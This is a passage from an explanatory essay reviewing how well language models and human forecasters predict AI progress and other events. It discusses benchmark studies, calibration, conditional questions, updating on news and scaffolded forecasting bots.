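If the 100 answers were independent, the gap in the first row would be about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hindsight is a better explanation, because the researchers recruited people after many of the advances had happened. They told people to skip any advances they recognised, but someone who has followed AI since 2023 knows roughly what has become possible even if they haven't read a particular paper, whereas GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. A fair comparison would have people and a current model make their forecasts before the events.

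Wu and colleagues used 500 events to try to separate lack of knowledge from lack of forecasting ability. They compared models without search, with search limited to material from before the cutoff, and with unrestricted search. On dates after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 gained 0.07 from the older material and a further 0.44 from unrestricted search. They call the second gain a forecasting gap, but unrestricted search lets a model look up the answer, so even an ideal forecaster would have a gap. Its size depends on both how unpredictable the events were and how badly the model forecast them.

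### Predicting an experiment and predicting a field

A narrower task is to predict which of two research ideas will work better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards for language-processing research. Each pair came with a description of the goal, and the winner was the idea that scored better on the leaderboard. The researchers removed results and model names from the descriptions, then checked the test pairs by hand.

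A small model with eight billion parameters, trained on most of the pairs, picked the winner in 77.1% of the 869 others, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A version trained to give reasons before answering reached 71.35%. The best version's 16-point lead over GPT-5 would be about seven standard errors if the pairs were independent. Many pairs share a leaderboard, but even if that made the variance five times as large, the lead would be more than three standard errors.

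Before training, the same small model had an accuracy of 30% according to the abstract and 20.13% according to the introduction. Guessing between two options should be right half the time, so the model probably gave some unusable or inconsistent answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give usable, consistent answers.

The main test also isn't strictly a forecast, because Mule and colleagues divided ideas from each period between training and testing. The model could therefore learn from research published at the same time as the test ideas, or later. They report that the skill carried over to 705 pairs from other fields, with results published since 2024, and to 1,750 pairs that another team had collected. Those tests are more relevant to forecasting, but they still concern ideas that somebody had already tried.

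Predicting an entire field is harder. Suppose a method has a 40% chance of attracting a team with enough computing power, a 50% chance of working if the team tries it, and a 60% chance of being published before the deadline if it works. The chance of a published success is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. A model trained on pairs of completed experiments learns only about the chance that the method works, not about money, computing power or publication.

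Progress in a field also depends on the best of many attempts. If 50 independent teams each have a 3% chance of breaking a record, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. With ten teams, it is 26%. A forecaster who correctly expects each team to fail can badly underestimate the field's progress, especially if the number of teams is growing. Organisers should test models both on comparing pairs of ideas and on forecasting a field's progress, and shouldn't treat a good score on the first as evidence of skill at the second.

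### Do models underestimate AI progress?

Alexander claims that human and AI forecasters underestimate AI every year, and he links to Todd as evidence. But Todd's examples are mostly human forecasts, including some that Todd made for the LEAP expert panel.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
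| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
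| AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two rows, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. Some of the rise in FrontierMath scores may come from Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 32% and 94%.

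Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate how quickly low scores can grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects two more points per period will predict 10% after three more periods, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 32%.

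Some experts told Alexander that there is no problem to explain. Todd's first reason suggests how they could be right. A forecaster in early 2025 might have given equal odds to the slow trend and the fast one, and put every median halfway between them. Every forecast would then turn out too low if the fast trend held, or too high if the slow one did. A list of ten errors would be the result of one even gamble, much like the hidden coin toss that Paleka and colleagues describe.

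That defence weakens if the same error happens repeatedly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved. If we treat those results as a single event with a 10% chance, and the errors since 2025 as an independent event with a 50% chance, the chance of both is about 5%. Using the 2022 experts' average of 24.6% instead, it is about 12%. These figures are rough, and people remember surprising forecasts more readily than accurate ones, so the figures give some reason to suspect a persistent bias but don't prove one.

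The errors went in both directions. Todd's median forecast for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Naam attributes part of the gap between test scores and practical progress to tests favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

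The evidence for models is much more limited. CUSP's late dates are unreliable, as explained above, and OSWorld and Alexander's 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem are single cases. Another single case comes from Alexander's trial of FutureSearch's system, which gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. Its explanation described this as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration".

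It is unclear whether the 7% allowed for such acceleration. If it didn't, and acceleration had a 20% chance of happening and would raise the chance of success to 40%, the overall probability would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 40% = 13.6%, almost double. Underestimating AI could therefore distort forecasts on subjects that seem to have little to do with it. Organisers could check for this by asking for the probability of rapid AI progress, and for the same forecast with and without it.

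### Forecasts under 5%

CUSP provides some evidence that models are overconfident, but little evidence about small probabilities. Wu and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. A gap of 25 percentage points could mean, for example, that a model is right half the time but has an average confidence of 75%. For questions about whether an advance would happen, the gap was between 16 and 31 points for all six models. For questions about which method would work, it was 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at least 20 for the others.

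So the same model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly calibrated on another. Neither result shows whether events that a model puts at 1% happen 1% of the time. Because 43% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, a model would rarely have had good reason to give a probability of 1%.

The bot tournaments suggest more directly that at least some bots give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it is worthwhile to average several forecasts, correct their calibration afterwards, and cap them, which means replacing very low and very high probabilities with less extreme ones. If the extreme forecasts were accurate, capping would make the average score worse.

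The same adjustment would damage a test of rare events. If a bot raises every forecast below 2% to 2%, it can't distinguish a risk of one in 50 from one in 1,000, and it overstates the second twentyfold. A developer who tunes a system on ordinary questions could easily add such a minimum, because it limits how much a few badly wrong forecasts can hurt the score. Organisers should ask entrants for their forecasts both with and without these limits.

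Rounding could add to the problem. If models favour a few familiar numbers here, as they did in the confidence test by Dai and Wang, they might answer 1%, 2% or 5% when the evidence supports 0.3%.

Models can also miss how small risks add up over time, which may help explain why the more capable models tested by Merrill and colleagues forecast measles cases well two weeks ahead but badly 20 weeks ahead. If a trend has a 2% chance of suddenly changing course each week, a forecaster who ignores that chance misses a 4% risk over two weeks but a 33% risk over 20. In forecasts for AI policy, the equivalent error would be to extend a trend in spending or capability and ignore the small monthly chance of a war, a ban or a serious accident.

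These results are no substitute for comparing the number of events a model's probabilities imply with the number that occurred. ForecastBench's public data would allow this comparison for questions that the market or a base rate put under 5%. Most of those questions would concern subjects other than AI, but the comparison would at least show whether a model's small probabilities deserve any trust.

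### Conditional and combined questions

In Alexander's account of the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional test, the models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. He doesn't name the models or give their scores, so readers can't tell whether the errors were large enough to matter to a policymaker.

A model can misread a conditional question in at least two ways. In the earlier example, a laboratory has a 10% chance of pausing, and a break-in has a 60% chance after a pause and a 24% chance overall. A model that confuses "if" with "and" will answer 6%, the probability of both events, while one that ignores the condition will answer 24%. Organisers can identify the first error by raising the probability of a pause while keeping the chance of a break-in after a pause at 60%. The correct answer stays the same, but the answer from a model making this error rises.

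The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement. If confusion were the whole problem, one might expect the problem to disappear suddenly once a model understood the concept. The Freeciv test of Claude Opus 4.5 gives the experts' view some support. The word "if" didn't seem to confuse the model, but it may have had difficulty working out the consequences of a real change.

The experts wouldn't guess whether current models are better or worse at conditional forecasts than an average intelligent person, but they thought the best superforecasters were still better than the models. According to Alexander, the forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts.

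The paired questions in the 2024 version of ForecastBench can't establish how well models handle conditional questions, because Karger and colleagues had no human forecasts for them and many of the pairs were unrelated. When two events are unrelated, a model can get every combination right without conditional reasoning by multiplying its separate forecasts. If it gives the events probabilities of 30% and 40%, for example, the probability of both is 12%. A better test using the same data would include only pairs with a plausible connection and compare each model's answers with the results of multiplying its separate forecasts. A model whose answers were no more accurate than those results would not have shown any skill at conditional reasoning.

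### Revising forecasts after news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) examines whether models change their forecasts by the right amount when real news arrives, a skill related to conditional forecasting.

How much a forecast should change depends on how strongly the news favours one outcome. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a developer will release a new model this month. The developer then books a large venue, which is three times as likely if a release is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the new probability should be 25%. Moving to 12% would be too small a change, and moving to 60% would be too large. A test that only checks whether forecasts move in the right direction would pass both.

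*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that models' skill on real prediction-market questions varied greatly by topic. Adding news improved forecasts overall but also led to three kinds of error: recency bias, anchoring on rumours, and what the paper calls definition drift. These would be serious problems for AI questions. Rumours of new models circulate constantly, and the latest announcement often gets far more attention than the slower trend behind it. If definition drift means losing track of a question's exact terms, a model might treat a headline that an AI "solved" a problem as sufficient even when the question requires independent confirmation.

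Organisers can measure these errors by giving a model the same question three times: without news, with a relevant report, and with a report that sounds important but is irrelevant. The third forecast should match the first. Any difference larger than the usual variation between repeated answers would show that the model reacts to news merely because it is new.

### What models do well

AI forecasters' clearest strength is how much research they can do. FutureSearch's system started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes of receiving Alexander's question about respiratory infections, and it finished in five minutes. According to Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, an AI forecaster can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it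 checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

The author argues that people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for a proper analysis. A system that can look up the history behind each part of a forecast needs less judgement, so base rates become a strength too. He has a commercial interest in the technology but also lists its faults. AI forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, sometimes apply probability incorrectly or give too much weight to their own reasoning, and miss connections that another forecaster would make.

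Tournament results give some evidence that research improves bots' forecasts. In the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat the same kind of model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress. Bots that used more search services also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. The extra services may not be the cause, since developers who pay for several are probably more careful in other ways.

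These strengths depend on relevant information being available. In the *Financial Times* test cited by Good Judgment, the AI system could use market prices. A question about the first AI incident of its kind, or about what would follow a pause at a leading laboratory, may have no market and little history. Base rates also help least when a field is changing quickly. Wide search and inexpensive forecasts should therefore give models a larger advantage on questions about AI laws and company spending, where there are many documents to read, than on questions about unprecedented accidents.

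On all these subjects, language models are cheap enough to run on more questions than a person could reasonably answer. A model can answer the same question under ten different conditions, or reconsider 1,000 small risks every month. Its answers are useful for finding contradictions or choosing which risks deserve expert attention, even before anyone has established how accurate the model is.

### Results that may be out of date

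None of the studies above tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and some of their findings are more likely than others to hold for newer models.

| Finding | Newest model tested | Does it probably still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| People beat the model on AI advances (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Doubtful. GPT-5.4 did 26 points better than GPT-4o at recognising methods |
| Models are near chance on whether advances will happen (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Possibly. Newer models did no better than older ones, but the questions may be to blame |
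| A small trained model beats a frontier model at comparing ideas (Mule and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Uncertain. A newer frontier model could have closed the gap, and so could training one for the task |
| Models do worse on conditional questions (Alexander) | Unnamed models from about late 2025 | Probably in part. The experts he interviewed expect gradual improvement |

CUSP's events end in March 2026, while the training data for Astra runs to April and for Opus 5.5 to June. That data may cover every event in the set, so a higher score from either model could come from memorization rather than better forecasting. A fair test would need advances from after those dates, along with expected advances that did not happen.
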